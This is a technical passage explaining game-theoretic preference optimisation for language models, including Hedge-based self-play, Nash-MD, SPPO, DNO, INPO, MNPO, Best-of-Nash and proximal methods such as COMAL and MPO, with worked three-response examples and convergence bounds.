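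A's probability is moving away from 1/3, its value in the von Neumann winner. A's win rate stays above one half as long as B's probability is more than a third of C's, so A's probability keeps growing, mostly by taking from B's. Once A's probability is more than twice B's, C's win rate also rises above one half, and C's probability begins to grow. The policies circle the winner in this way, and the theorem guarantees only that their average approaches it.

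A KL penalty turns the equality into an inequality that still points the right way. Let the payoff of policy π in round t be the penalised score J(π, π_t). The learner still scores ½ against itself. The average policy is at most as far from π_ref as its components are on average, because the KL divergence is convex. It follows that

gap(π̄) ≤ external regret / T,

and since the gap is at least β KL(π̄ || π*), the average policy's divergence from the regularised Nash policy is at most the regret divided by βT. Hedge's bound does not carry over unchanged, because the penalty contains logarithms of probabilities, which can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1. The corresponding update, as Nan and colleagues write it, uses P(y beats π_t) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) as the payoff of y. With suitable step sizes it converges to the regularised Nash policy.

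### When each round yields one noisy duel

Hedge needs to know, after every round, how likely each response was to beat the current policy, but a comparison supplies only one win or loss. The usual remedy is to draw both responses from π_t, hold the duel and feed Hedge an estimate:

û_t(y) = 1/π_t(y) if y was the first response and it won, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the second policy in the table produces B and then C, and B wins. The estimate for B is 1/0.322, or about 3.1, and the estimates for A and C are zero. B's true win rate is 0.458, so this estimate is far off, but it is right on average. B comes up first 32.2% of the time and wins 45.8% of those duels, so the average estimate is 0.322 × 0.458 × (1/0.322) = 0.458.

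Dividing by the probability of the response corrects for how rarely the learner tries it, but makes the payoffs much noisier. The regret bound rises from order √(T log K) to order √(TK log K). With exact win rates, going from three responses to three million raises the bound less than fourfold. When the learner sees only single duels, the bound isn't useful until the number of rounds is well above the number of responses.

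Swamy and colleagues prove that SPO still approaches a von Neumann winner at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Since a duel is evidence about both responses, they form an estimate for each and combine the two with fixed weights. They also mix a little of the uniform policy into π_t, so that every response keeps a reasonable chance of being tried. People cannot label comparisons one at a time while a model waits, so Swamy and colleagues also let the learner freeze its policy and collect a batch. Batches of √T duels would slow convergence, raising regret from order T^(1/2) to order T^(3/4), but the regret per duel would still go to zero.

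Sparring applies the two-learner argument directly to duels. Each of two learners proposes a response, the oracle compares them, and the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. Dudík and colleagues credit the idea to Nir Ailon and colleagues, who suggested it in 2014 without working out the details. Their own version, Sparring Exp4.P, also takes account of the prompt. It has a finite set Π of policies, each of which picks one of K responses for any prompt, and it compares the learner with the best policy in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret over T duels is at most a constant times

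√(KT log(|Π|/δ)).

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts and preferences. If they are instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the average of either learner's mixtures over policies is an approximate von Neumann winner.

It matters that Exp4.P's regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all opponents in Π at once, because the strongest opponent depends on which policies the learner happened to use, and therefore on chance in the duels. Simpler algorithms for this kind of feedback usually bound expected regret against each opponent fixed in advance, which doesn't cover an opponent that depends on how the duels turned out.

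Sparring Exp4.P needs few comparisons even when there are many policies. Squaring the number of policies only doubles its logarithm, so the bound rises by a factor of about 1.4. But the algorithm stores and updates a weight for every policy. With 2^100 policies, the logarithm is only about 69, but the algorithm would need about 10^30 weights.

Dudík and colleagues therefore offer two algorithms that avoid listing the policies. Both first run random duels, then solve the game defined by the recorded results. They rely on a "classification oracle", an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the loss for each response to each prompt and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. SparringFPL runs two learners that each add random noise to the past results and choose the policy that does best on the noisy results. In ProjectedGD, one learner faces an opponent that always plays its best reply,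 as in Freund and Schapire's proof of the minimax theorem.

Avoiding the list requires more comparisons and more computation. Regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2), so after a million duels it would be on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring the other factors. The number of classifier calls grows like T^(4/3), which is a hundred million for a million duels.

### Tasks with many steps

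When a robot or game player makes a sequence of decisions, the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the number of decision points. With 100 decision points and three actions at each, there are 3^100 strategies, and Hedge would have to store a probability for every one.

In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues found a way round this for games such as poker, where players hide information from each other. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation, runs a separate learner at each decision point that a player can tell apart, such as "I hold a king and my opponent has raised". Each learner chooses only among the actions available there, so the 100 decision points need 300 numbers. An action's payoff is the expected final result, weighted by the probability that the game would reach that point if the player did everything possible to get there. That probability depends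 only on chance and the opponent, and the name "counterfactual" comes from the "if". Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over whole strategies is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate points. Keeping every local regret low therefore keeps the overall regret low, and in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

In SPO's theory, Swamy and colleagues similarly place a copy of Hedge at each history, meaning everything that has happened in the episode so far. They use histories rather than states because the oracle evaluates the whole episode, so an action's value can depend on what came before it. An action's payoff is the expected win rate of the complete episode against the current policy π_t, if the learner takes that action and then follows π_t to the end.

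The proof uses a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. Take any rival policy π. Its advantage over π_t is the sum, over the H steps of an episode, of how much better π's choice of action is than π_t's, averaged over the histories that π would visit. Hedge keeps the total of each such difference over T rounds below 4√(T log A), where A is the number of actions. Adding up the H steps, doubling for the two players and dividing by T, Swamy and colleagues find that the average policy is within

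8H √(log A / T)

of a von Neumann winner. Gaps by their measure are four times as large as those defined earlier, so the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half by at most 2H√(log A / T). For a task of ten steps with three actions each, the bound guarantees the earlier figure of 0.023 after 800,000 rounds instead of 1,000. Of that 800-fold increase, a factor of 100 comes from squaring the number of steps, and a factor of 8 from looser constants.

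The number of histories does not appear in the bound, but the algorithm must update at every one, which is impossible for a real robot. The practical version of SPO gives each episode a reward equal to its win rate against other recent episodes, usually 10 to 100 of them, divides that reward equally among the episode's steps, and passes it to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues prove that this division does not change which policies are best, but the 1/√T guarantee no longer covers the practical version.

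For language models, treating a whole response as one action is simpler and reduces SPO to Hedge on each prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^2500 texts of 500 tokens. Hedge's bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 5,800, so with exact win rates Hedge would guarantee an excess of at most 0.023 after about five million rounds. Updating 10^2500 probabilities in each round is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds.

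### A faster rate when one policy is clearly best

A rate of 1/√T is slow, since cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate for Hedge when one policy clearly stands out. Their condition has two parts. The best policy must beat each of the others by at least a margin Δ, on the scale from −1 to 1, and no other policy may beat a third by more than Δ. With K policies, the average is then within about

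(1 + 2K log T) / (ΔT)

of the von Neumann winner.

Under these conditions, every inferior policy falls further behind the best one each round, by at least Δ/2 times the probability that the opponent plays the best policy. That probability starts at 1/K and never drops below it, so the inferior policies' probabilities shrink exponentially. After roughly (2K/Δ) log T rounds, the learner plays the best policy almost all the time and its regret barely grows.

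The faster rate gives a better bound only after many rounds. Suppose there are three policies and the best beats the others 60% of the time, so that Δ = 0.2. After 1,000 rounds the fast bound is 0.21, which is worse than the ordinary bound of 0.094 on the same scale. After 100,000 rounds the fast bound is 0.0035, compared with 0.0094 for the ordinary bound.

The second part of the condition is also strict, and can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B's margin over C is much larger than either of A's margins. Hedge starts by moving towards B, which does best against the uniform policy, and can favour A only after C has become rare. The theorem does not cover this case, although the ordinary 1/√T bound does.

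### More than two players

The two-learner proof worked because the players' payoffs always added up to the same number, so the payoffs from actual play canceled when the two players' regrets were added. Low regret guarantees less in games without that property.

Two players can both have no regret even though their average policies do not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses A or B, and they score only if they match. Matching on A gives the first player 2 points and the second 1, and matching on B gives them 1 and 2. If they match in every round, alternating between A and B, each averages 1.5 points. Against the same choices by the second player, the first would have averaged 1 by always choosing A and 0.5 by always choosing B. The same is true for the second player with A and B swapped, so neither has any regret. Each player's average policy is an even mix of A and B. If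 both followed these policies independently, the first player would average 0.75 points but could average 1 by always choosing A.

The players have reached a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint choices, here half "both A" and half "both B", from which no player can gain by switching to a fixed choice while the others play as before. No-regret play always leads to such distributions, with any number of players and any payoffs. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, and averaging each player's policy separately removes the correlation.

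Constant-sum payoffs do not solve the problem when there are three players. We can make any two-player game constant-sum, without changing it for those two players, by adding a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to a constant.

This matters for Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, who train language models as a game among n policies. They argue that a single opponent is too narrow a stand-in for feedback that comes from many annotators, criteria and reward models. In their method (MNPO), each policy tries to beat all the others while paying a KL penalty. The idealised update for player i is

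new π_i(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the other players' π_j(y)) × exp(η × average of P(y beats π_j)).

Wu and colleagues claim that when all players share one preference oracle, the average policy comes within O(1/√T) of a Nash equilibrium. They attribute this to the game's constant-sum structure, but the example with the idle third player shows that this structure alone is not enough. The claim can still be justified for the payoffs in the update, because each is an average of two-player contests and the two scores in every contest add up to one. Adding up all n regrets then cancels the record of play as before. This argument does not extend to oracles that compare one response with a whole group at once, which MNPO's formal objective also allows.

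Even where the guarantee holds, it adds little to the two-player one. If all n policies start from the same model and share an oracle, they receive the same payoffs and remain identical. Their geometric mean is then the current policy, and the update is ordinary Hedge in self-play. If the policies differ, each one is updated from the others' previous policies instead of its own, so Hedge's regret proof does not apply without changes. The idealised update also omits the KL penalty, so its target is the von Neumann winner rather than the regularised equilibrium that Wu and colleagues define.

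In the main experiments, the extra players are earlier checkpoints of the same model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 54.3% with two players, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. A single reward model supplied the training preferences, and such preferences cannot form cycles. The improvement must therefore come from something other than handling cyclic preferences, perhaps the steadying effect of averaging over several checkpoints.

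In a second version, each player has its own reward model. Three players again did better than two, by 1.8 to 3.9 points depending on the reward model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this game is not constant-sum and that they have no proof of convergence for it. They suggest coarse correlated equilibrium as a possible basis for future theory. However, such an equilibrium describes how several policies behave together and guarantees nothing about any one of them used alone, which would be a problem for developers because they usually deploy one model.

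## How is a no-regret update turned into training for a language model?

Hedge needs a win rate for every possible response and a normalising sum, Z_t, over all of them, and nobody can compute either for a language model. The model's probabilities also can't be edited one by one, because they come from a network with billions of weights, and changing the weights to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

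Four methods published in 2023 and 2024 get around these obstacles: Nash-MD, SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and INPO. Each takes as its target the policy that a Hedge-like update would produce, and moves the network towards it by gradient descent on sampled responses. They differ in how they estimate win rates and how they eliminate Z_t. The formulas below omit the prompt x where it is not needed.

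### Playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD for the game with a KL penalty. Each round begins by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

The mixture is geometric, meaning that it multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. Hedge then starts from the mixture and also plays against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y beats π_mix)).

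The mixture already pulls the policy towards π_ref, so the payoff needs no penalty term. Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game has the same form but uses the win rate against π_t rather than against the mixture. Using the mixture as the opponent let Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy converges, not only the average policy.

For a language model, they replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The model produces a response y, the mixture produces a rival y', and a preference model compares them. Training then moves the weights in the direction

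∇ log π(y|x) · [ P(y beats y') − ½ − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The first factor is the direction that makes y more likely, so the update raises the probability of y when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. This avoids both of Hedge's obstacles, because results against random rivals average out to the win rate and the network's probabilities add up to one by construction. Subtracting ½ makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

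Sampling whole texts from π_mix would require another sum too large to compute, so the practical version mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time and sums only over the vocabulary. This approximates the true mixture and requires running both models. The reference policy's share can also be chosen freely, from zero, which is plain self-play, to one, which trains the model only to beat the reference policy. In a summarisation experiment, shares between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best.

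Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) object in *Direct Nash Optimization* that such methods need fresh samples after every small update while the payoffs keep changing, which can make training unstable. The other three methods work in a few large rounds. In each round, the model answers thousands of prompts, a judge compares the answers, and developers fit the network to the results by regression.

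### Fitting the network to win rates

Taking the logarithm of Hedge's update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit the network to this equation directly. They call their method SPPO, and developed it independently of SPO, the similarly named method of Swamy and colleagues. The model produces five responses to each prompt, and a judge compares them all. Each response's average score against the five, including a tie with itself, serves as its estimated win rate P̂. SPPO then replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2 and minimises

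[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y beats π_t) − ½) ]².

Training should make a response more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half the time.

The constant is accurate when η is small. The average win rate against π_t is always ½, so log Z_t is at least η/2, and by Hoeffding's lemma it is at most η/2 + η²/8. But Wu, Sun and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments. A response that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9, so its log-ratio should reach 400. If the response is 500 tokens long, each token would have to become 2.2 times as likely on average, which is impossible if the model already gives those tokens a typical probability above 0.45. With this setting, the loss is better understood as moving the policy in the right direction than as computing Hedge's next policy.

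Comparing two responses to the same prompt would remove log Z_t exactly, as it does in DPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues instead designed SPPO to give each response its own target, because a loss on pairs controls only the gap between the two log-ratios. When there are few pairs for each prompt, training can widen that gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls faster.

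Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) does use pairs. For responses y and y', let

q = σ( P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t) ),

q̂ = σ( (1/η) · [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y')) ] ).

DNO minimises the cross-entropy −q log q̂ − (1−q) log(1−q̂), which is lowest when q̂ = q. The difference in log-ratios is then η times the difference in win rates, as in the Hedge update.

Accurate win rates take many comparisons to estimate, so Rosset and colleagues simplify the loss by setting q to 1 for every training pair. This turns it into DPO's loss with π_t as the reference policy. But win rates differ by at most 1, so the actual q cannot exceed σ(1), or 0.73. To bring it closer to 1, they multiply the win rates and 1/η by the same constant, which leaves Hedge's target unchanged. With a constant of 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives q = 0.99, but a difference of 0.1 still gives only 0.73. They therefore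 keep only pairs with a large win-rate difference.

Practical DNO is essentially DPO repeated on fresh data, as Wu, Sun and colleagues point out, but it may still find an equilibrium. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs from π_t ranks responses by their win rates against π_t, the same payoffs that Hedge uses. If π_t is a von Neumann winner, every response it uses wins half the time against π_t, so the fitted rewards are equal and DPO does not change the policy. This argument requires unfiltered pairs from π_t, which practical DNO does not use.

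Rosset and colleagues also stress that each exact update beats the policy before it. The new policy maximises P(π beats π_t) − KL(π || π_t)/η, and keeping the old policy would score ½, so the new one must win at least half the time. When preferences are cyclic, however, each policy can beat its predecessor while the sequence circles the equilibrium without getting closer.

### INPO's loss, step by step

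SPPO and the exact form of DNO need win rates for individual responses. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives a loss that needs only the winner of each comparison. The method, INPO, also includes the KL penalty towards π_ref, which the main versions of SPPO and DNO leave out.

With the penalised payoff, P(y beats π_t) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), Hedge's next policy is

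π_{t+1}(y) = exp(η P(y beats π_t)) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) / Z_t.

Now take the logarithm of this equation for two responses, y and y', and subtract, which cancels Z_t as in DPO. For any policy π, define

h_t(π, y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − ηβ log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1−ηβ) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')].

The target policy satisfies

h_t(π_{t+1}, y, y') = η [ P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t) ]

for every pair. It is the only policy that does, because these equations fix the ratio between any two probabilities and the probabilities must add up to one. Training could therefore minimise the average of

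( h_t(π, y, y') − η [ P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t) ] )²

over pairs drawn from π_t. This loss has no Z_t, but it still contains win rates.

The last step is to hold a single comparison, put the winner first and use a constant target:

INPO loss = average of ( h_t(π, y⁺, y⁻) − η/2 )².

Every comparison uses the same target, however strongly one response is preferred. The average target still reflects the strength of the preference, because the weaker response sometimes wins and the target then applies in the opposite direction. If y beats y' 80% of the time, the average target for h_t(π, y, y') is 0.8 × η/2 − 0.2 × η/2 = 0.3η. If y wins 55% of the time, it is 0.05η.

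To see that the two losses have the same minimum, write h_t(π, y, y') as s(y) − s(y'), where s(y) collects the three logarithms for y, and write p(y) for P(y beats π_t). Expanding the squares produces an h_t² term in both losses. Its average is the same in both, since swapping the responses only changes the sign of h_t. The other terms that depend on π are

−2η × average of [s(y) − s(y')] · [p(y) − p(y')] in the loss with win rates, and

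−η × average of [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)] in the loss with single comparisons.

Both terms equal −2η × average of s(y) · [2p(y) − 1]. This holds for the first because p(y) averages ½, and for the second because each response wins with probability p(y) and loses with probability 1 − p(y). The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimises both.

The proof works only if both responses are independent draws from the current policy. Drawing y' from π_t makes y's overall chance of winning equal to its win rate against π_t, and drawing y from π_t as well makes the average win rate ½. If both responses came from another policy μ, the same loss would produce an update based on win rates against μ. For example, pairs collected once from the reference policy would train the model only to beat that policy, no matter how many rounds followed.

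### One update on the three-response example

In the running example, suppose training starts from a reference policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Let β = 0.1 and η = 2, so the target η/2 is 1. Against the reference policy, A wins 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, B wins 40% and C wins 50%.

| Pair | First response wins | Average target from single comparisons | Gap required by the win rates |
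|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 0.6 | 2 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.3 |
| B and C | 70% | 0.4 | 2 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.2 |
| C and A | 60% | 0.2 | 2 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.1 |

No policy can match the average targets. The gaps s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) must add up to zero, but the targets add up to 1.2 because the preferences form a cycle. Least squares finds the best compromise, weighting each pair by how often it is drawn. A and B make up 25% of the draws, C and A another 25%, and B and C 12.5%. In the remaining draws, a response is paired with itself, which provides no information. The best compromise is 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, exactly the gaps that the win rates require.

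The new policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.549, 0.203 and 0.248. If the pairs had come from a uniform policy, the fitted gaps would have been 0.2, 0 and −0.2. C's probability would not have risen relative to B's, even though C beats the answer the model gives half the time.

The penalty has no effect in this first round, because the current policy is still the reference policy. In the second round the win rates are 0.536, 0.385 and 0.514. The penalty lowers A's payoff by 0.009 and raises B's by 0.021, because A is now more common than in the reference policy and B is less common. The next policy is (0.577, 0.168, 0.255). Without the penalty, A's probability would have been 0.586.

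### The training loop in practice

The published experiments with the three regression methods followed much the same routine.

| | SPPO | DNO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per round | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | a new set each round |
| Responses per prompt | 5 | 5, plus one from GPT-4 Turbo | 8 |
| Judge | PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo, scoring all six answers on a 6-point scale | a preference model or a reward model |
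| Training pairs | the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | winners scoring at least 5, usually with a lead of 2 points or more | the winner and loser of a tournament |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 (6 in the largest run) | 3 |

INPO's tournament needs only 11 comparisons for eight responses. The first four split the responses into winners and losers. Three more find the best of the winners, and another three find the worst of the losers. The last compares the best response with the worst, and Zhang and colleagues train on the pair only if the best one wins.

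In experiments from 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt practical DNO from its published description (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). GPT-4o judged the answers and also supplied the extra ones. Three rounds over about 64,000 prompts took about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

This routine departs from the theorems in several ways, including the number of rounds. In the notation used here, INPO's experiments use η = 200 and β ≈ 0.0017. With that β and three rounds, the paper's bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the final policy would exceed two million, which is too large to guarantee anything, even with the step sizes that the theorem prescribes. The gains in these experiments therefore need an explanation other than convergence to an equilibrium.

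The theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of each round's loss. SPPO and DNO stop after about one pass over the data, and SPPO's targets can be unreachable even with more training. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single round, and this bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows. But the bound assumes that the network can represent the target policy, and it is useful only if the sampled pairs cover the relevant responses well. Tsai and colleagues note that neither condition is guaranteed for a neural network.

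INPO's proof requires the two responses in a pair to be independent draws from π_t. Filtering breaks this rule by keeping the best and worst of eight responses. The proof also relies on the weaker response sometimes winning, which is why a 55% preference gets a smaller average target than an 80% one. Discarding the pairs in which the expected loser wins removes many of these cases.

DNO departs further from the rule by adding answers from a stronger model and reusing pairs from earlier rounds. In the runs of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer was the winner in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the round, so the model was partly learning to imitate GPT-4o. Its opponent was a mix of its current version, its past versions and GPT-4o. The theory treats these departures as errors, but they may be useful in practice, since removing either the GPT-4o answers or the old pairs lowered benchmark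 scores, although each result comes from a single run.

The same experiments cast doubt on the reason for DNO's margin rule. Raising the minimum margin from one point to five cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, but changed benchmark scores by at most 2.4 points. A large margin on a 6-point scale also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in win rates, so the approximation behind the rule remains untested.

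Finally, the judge can change the preference game. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair turns a 60% preference into a certain win. In the running example, this would make all three leads equal and move the von Neumann winner from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to an even mixture. DNO's scores put the six answers to a prompt in a single order, as a reward model would. An answer's score may depend on the answers scored alongside it, so cycles could still appear between rounds, but Tsai and colleagues did not test how their method handles cyclic preferences.

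Later methods have mostly kept this loop and changed the update inside it. A 2025 version, which shares several authors with INPO, uses optimistic mirror descent, treating the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Extragradient preference optimisation, from the same year, takes a trial step, recalculates the payoffs there and uses them for the real step. Both aim to improve convergence. Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization adds more opponents, and Nan and colleagues add deliberate exploration.

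### Finding the equilibrium without retraining

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and solves a small game for every prompt. Its Best-of-Nash method samples N responses from the base model and asks a judge to compare every pair. A linear program then finds the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over the N responses, and the user receives a response drawn from it. Because the list of responses is short, the method doesn't need regression or an approximation to Z_t.

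The linear program becomes slow as N grows, so Hosseini and colleagues also propose Nash Mirror Descent. It runs an optimistic form of Hedge on the same table of comparisons and averages the policies. Each update has an exact formula because the normalising sum has only N terms.

In the running example, Best-of-Nash returns the mixture (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) whenever all three responses appear in the sample, regardless of how often the base model produces each one. If C is missing, the method always answers A, which loses to C 60% of the time. With the reference policy above and eight samples, C is missing about 10% of the time.

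Best-of-Nash needs new comparisons for every prompt. The main experiments used 64 responses per prompt, so each answer required 2,016 comparisons. SPPO's entire training run needs about 600,000 comparisons (ten for each of 60,000 prompts), and Best-of-Nash would reach that number after about 300 prompts. The method makes most sense for a small number of important questions, or for a model whose weights the user cannot change.

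Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap, on the doubled scale that Nan and colleagues use, is at most 3εC if N is at least 4C log(2/ε). Here ε is the judge's typical error on pairs from the base model, and C equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. In the three-response example, C is 4. With a judge error of 0.05, the theorem requires 60 samples and guarantees only that no opponent wins more than 80% of the time. For a language model, the rarest response is so improbable that the bound is meaningless. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

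The experiments went better than the bound suggests. On a summarisation task, Best-of-Nash performed about as well as the same model trained with DPO. But it can choose only among responses that the base model produces. If the best answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a sample of 64 will miss it more than 99% of the time. Once such an answer has turned up in a sample, training can make it more common from one round to the next.

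## Is the final policy good, or only the average of all of them?

Hedge's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies it has used, but developers do not deploy that average. To use it, they would have to keep every policy from training and pick one at random to answer each prompt. Each answer would take no more computation than usual, but every policy would have to be ready to run. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 rounds would leave about 16 terabytes of models to serve. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) knew of nobody who had done this with language models.

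Averaging the networks' weights takes little compute, but it doesn't produce the average policy, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. In the summarisation experiments of Munos and colleagues, two models built from moving averages lost 60% and 55% of their comparisons with one of the Nash-MD models. So it matters how good the last policy is by itself.

### Why plain Hedge drifts outwards

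Suppose a von Neumann winner w gives every response positive probability, as in the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. No response beats w more than half the time. The average of the responses' win rates against w, weighted by their probabilities under w, is w's win rate against itself, which is one half. If any response won less than half the time, this average would be below one half, so every response wins exactly half the time. Therefore w wins exactly half the time against any policy.

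Now measure the distance from w to the current policy by KL(w || π_t). Substituting Hedge's update gives

KL(w || π_{t+1}) − KL(w || π_t) = log Z_t − η Σ w(y) P(y beats π_t)

= log Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t)) − η/2.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average win rate of π_t against itself is ½, so the sum is at least exp(η/2) and the difference is never negative. The difference is zero only if all responses do equally well against π_t, in which case π_t is already a von Neumann winner.

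In the running example, the divergence is 0.0872 for the uniform policy. With η = 1, it rises to 0.0883 after one round and 0.0895 after two. A smaller η slows this drift but does not reverse it. The rise per round is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so halving η cuts the rise to a quarter. The policy then takes twice as many rounds to circle the equilibrium, and it still ends each cycle farther away than it started.

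Hedge's final policy does converge when one response beats all the others and the step size η is small enough. In that case w always gives the best response, so it wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives another. This pulls the policy towards w by an amount proportional to η, while the drift away from w is proportional to η². If the best response beats each of the others at least 55% of the time, η = 0.09 is small enough. How much the failure to converge matters for language models therefore depends on how often preferences form cycles, which is poorly known.

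### A penalty pulls the policy inwards

With a KL penalty in the game, the final policy converges even when preferences are cyclic. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that every round satisfies

KL(π* || π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* || π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the regularised Nash policy. The pull towards the reference policy removes a fraction ηβ of the distance, and the finite step adds back at most 2η². With a constant step size the guarantee stalls at a divergence of 2η/β. Shrinking the steps according to η_t = 2/(β(t+2)) brings the bound down to 8/(β²(T+1)) after T rounds.

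The corresponding bound for INPO, from Zhang and colleagues, is

KL(π* || π_T) ≤ 32C² / (β²(T+1)).

C is the larger of 1 and βB, where B bounds |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| for every response y throughout training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that Zhang and colleagues assume this bound without verifying it, and that verifying it would not be easy. Nash-MD doesn't need this assumption because its payoff doesn't include the logarithm.

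With C = 1 and β = 0.1, INPO's bound falls to a divergence of 0.1 after about 32,000 rounds, and Nash-MD's after about 8,000. Published experiments use about three rounds. Even a divergence of 0.1 allows an error of up to 22 percentage points in the probability of a response.

The figure of 32,000 is too pessimistic, though. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues analyse the same exact update with a constant step size and show that each round multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ/2, if η is at most β/(β² + ½). For β = 0.1, the largest permitted step is 0.196. The starting divergence is at most 1/(2β), or 5, because π* must score at least one half against π_ref after its penalty is subtracted. Reducing the divergence from 5 to 0.1 then takes about 400 rounds, with no assumption about B. That is still more than a hundred times what developers run, and it assumes they know the win rates exactly.

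### What the penalty gives up

The policy now converges to π* instead of the von Neumann winner, so an opponent can beat it more than half the time. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, A beats π* about 52% of the time when β = 0.1 and 56% when β = 1.

No opponent can score more than one half against π* once both sides have paid the penalty. Applied to an opponent that always gives the response y, this means that

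P(y beats π*) ≤ ½ + β log(1/π_ref(y)).

If the reference policy produces y once in 1,000 tries and β = 0.01, then y can win at most 57% of the time. Any particular long text is far less likely than that. For a 500-token answer whose tokens each have probability 1/2, the natural logarithm of the inverse probability is about 347, and the limit is useless even with β = 0.0017, the value used in INPO's experiments.

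Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues treat this as a failure of alignment, because the Nash target was meant to be a policy that nothing beats. But the penalty is also used because judges are unreliable on unusual text, where they may wrongly prefer another response to one from π*.

### Letting the reference move

Two papers from October 2024 describe how to use the penalty for stability without settling for the solution of the penalised game. COMAL, the method of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose the same scheme in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, under the name MPO. The scheme is an old idea from optimisation theory, the proximal point method.

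A small change to the earlier proof explains why it works. Let ρ_n be the current reference and ρ_{n+1} the equilibrium of the game penalised towards it. Then

ρ_{n+1}(y) = ρ_n(y) · exp( P(y beats ρ_{n+1})/β ) / Z.

This is a Hedge step of size 1/β, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. Solving for ρ_n(y) and summing over all responses gives

1 = Z · Σ ρ_{n+1}(y) exp( −P(y beats ρ_{n+1})/β ) ≥ Z · exp(−1/(2β)),

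again by Jensen's inequality, so log Z is at most 1/(2β). Any von Neumann winner w beats ρ_{n+1} at least half the time. Therefore

KL(w || ρ_{n+1}) − KL(w || ρ_n) = log Z − P(w beats ρ_{n+1})/β ≤ 0.

Jensen's inequality, which showed that Hedge moves away from the equilibrium, now shows that the policy moves towards it. The argument works for any β, so developers can change the penalty during training without changing the target. A larger β makes the inner game easier to solve but keeps each new reference closer to the last one.

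Both papers prove that the references converge to a von Neumann winner, but neither paper's main theorems give the number of references needed. Summaries by other researchers differ. Zhou and colleagues list MPO's convergence as eventual, with no rate. A later comparison in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the EGPO paper, lists MPO as needing on the order of 1/δ² rounds to reach a gap of δ.

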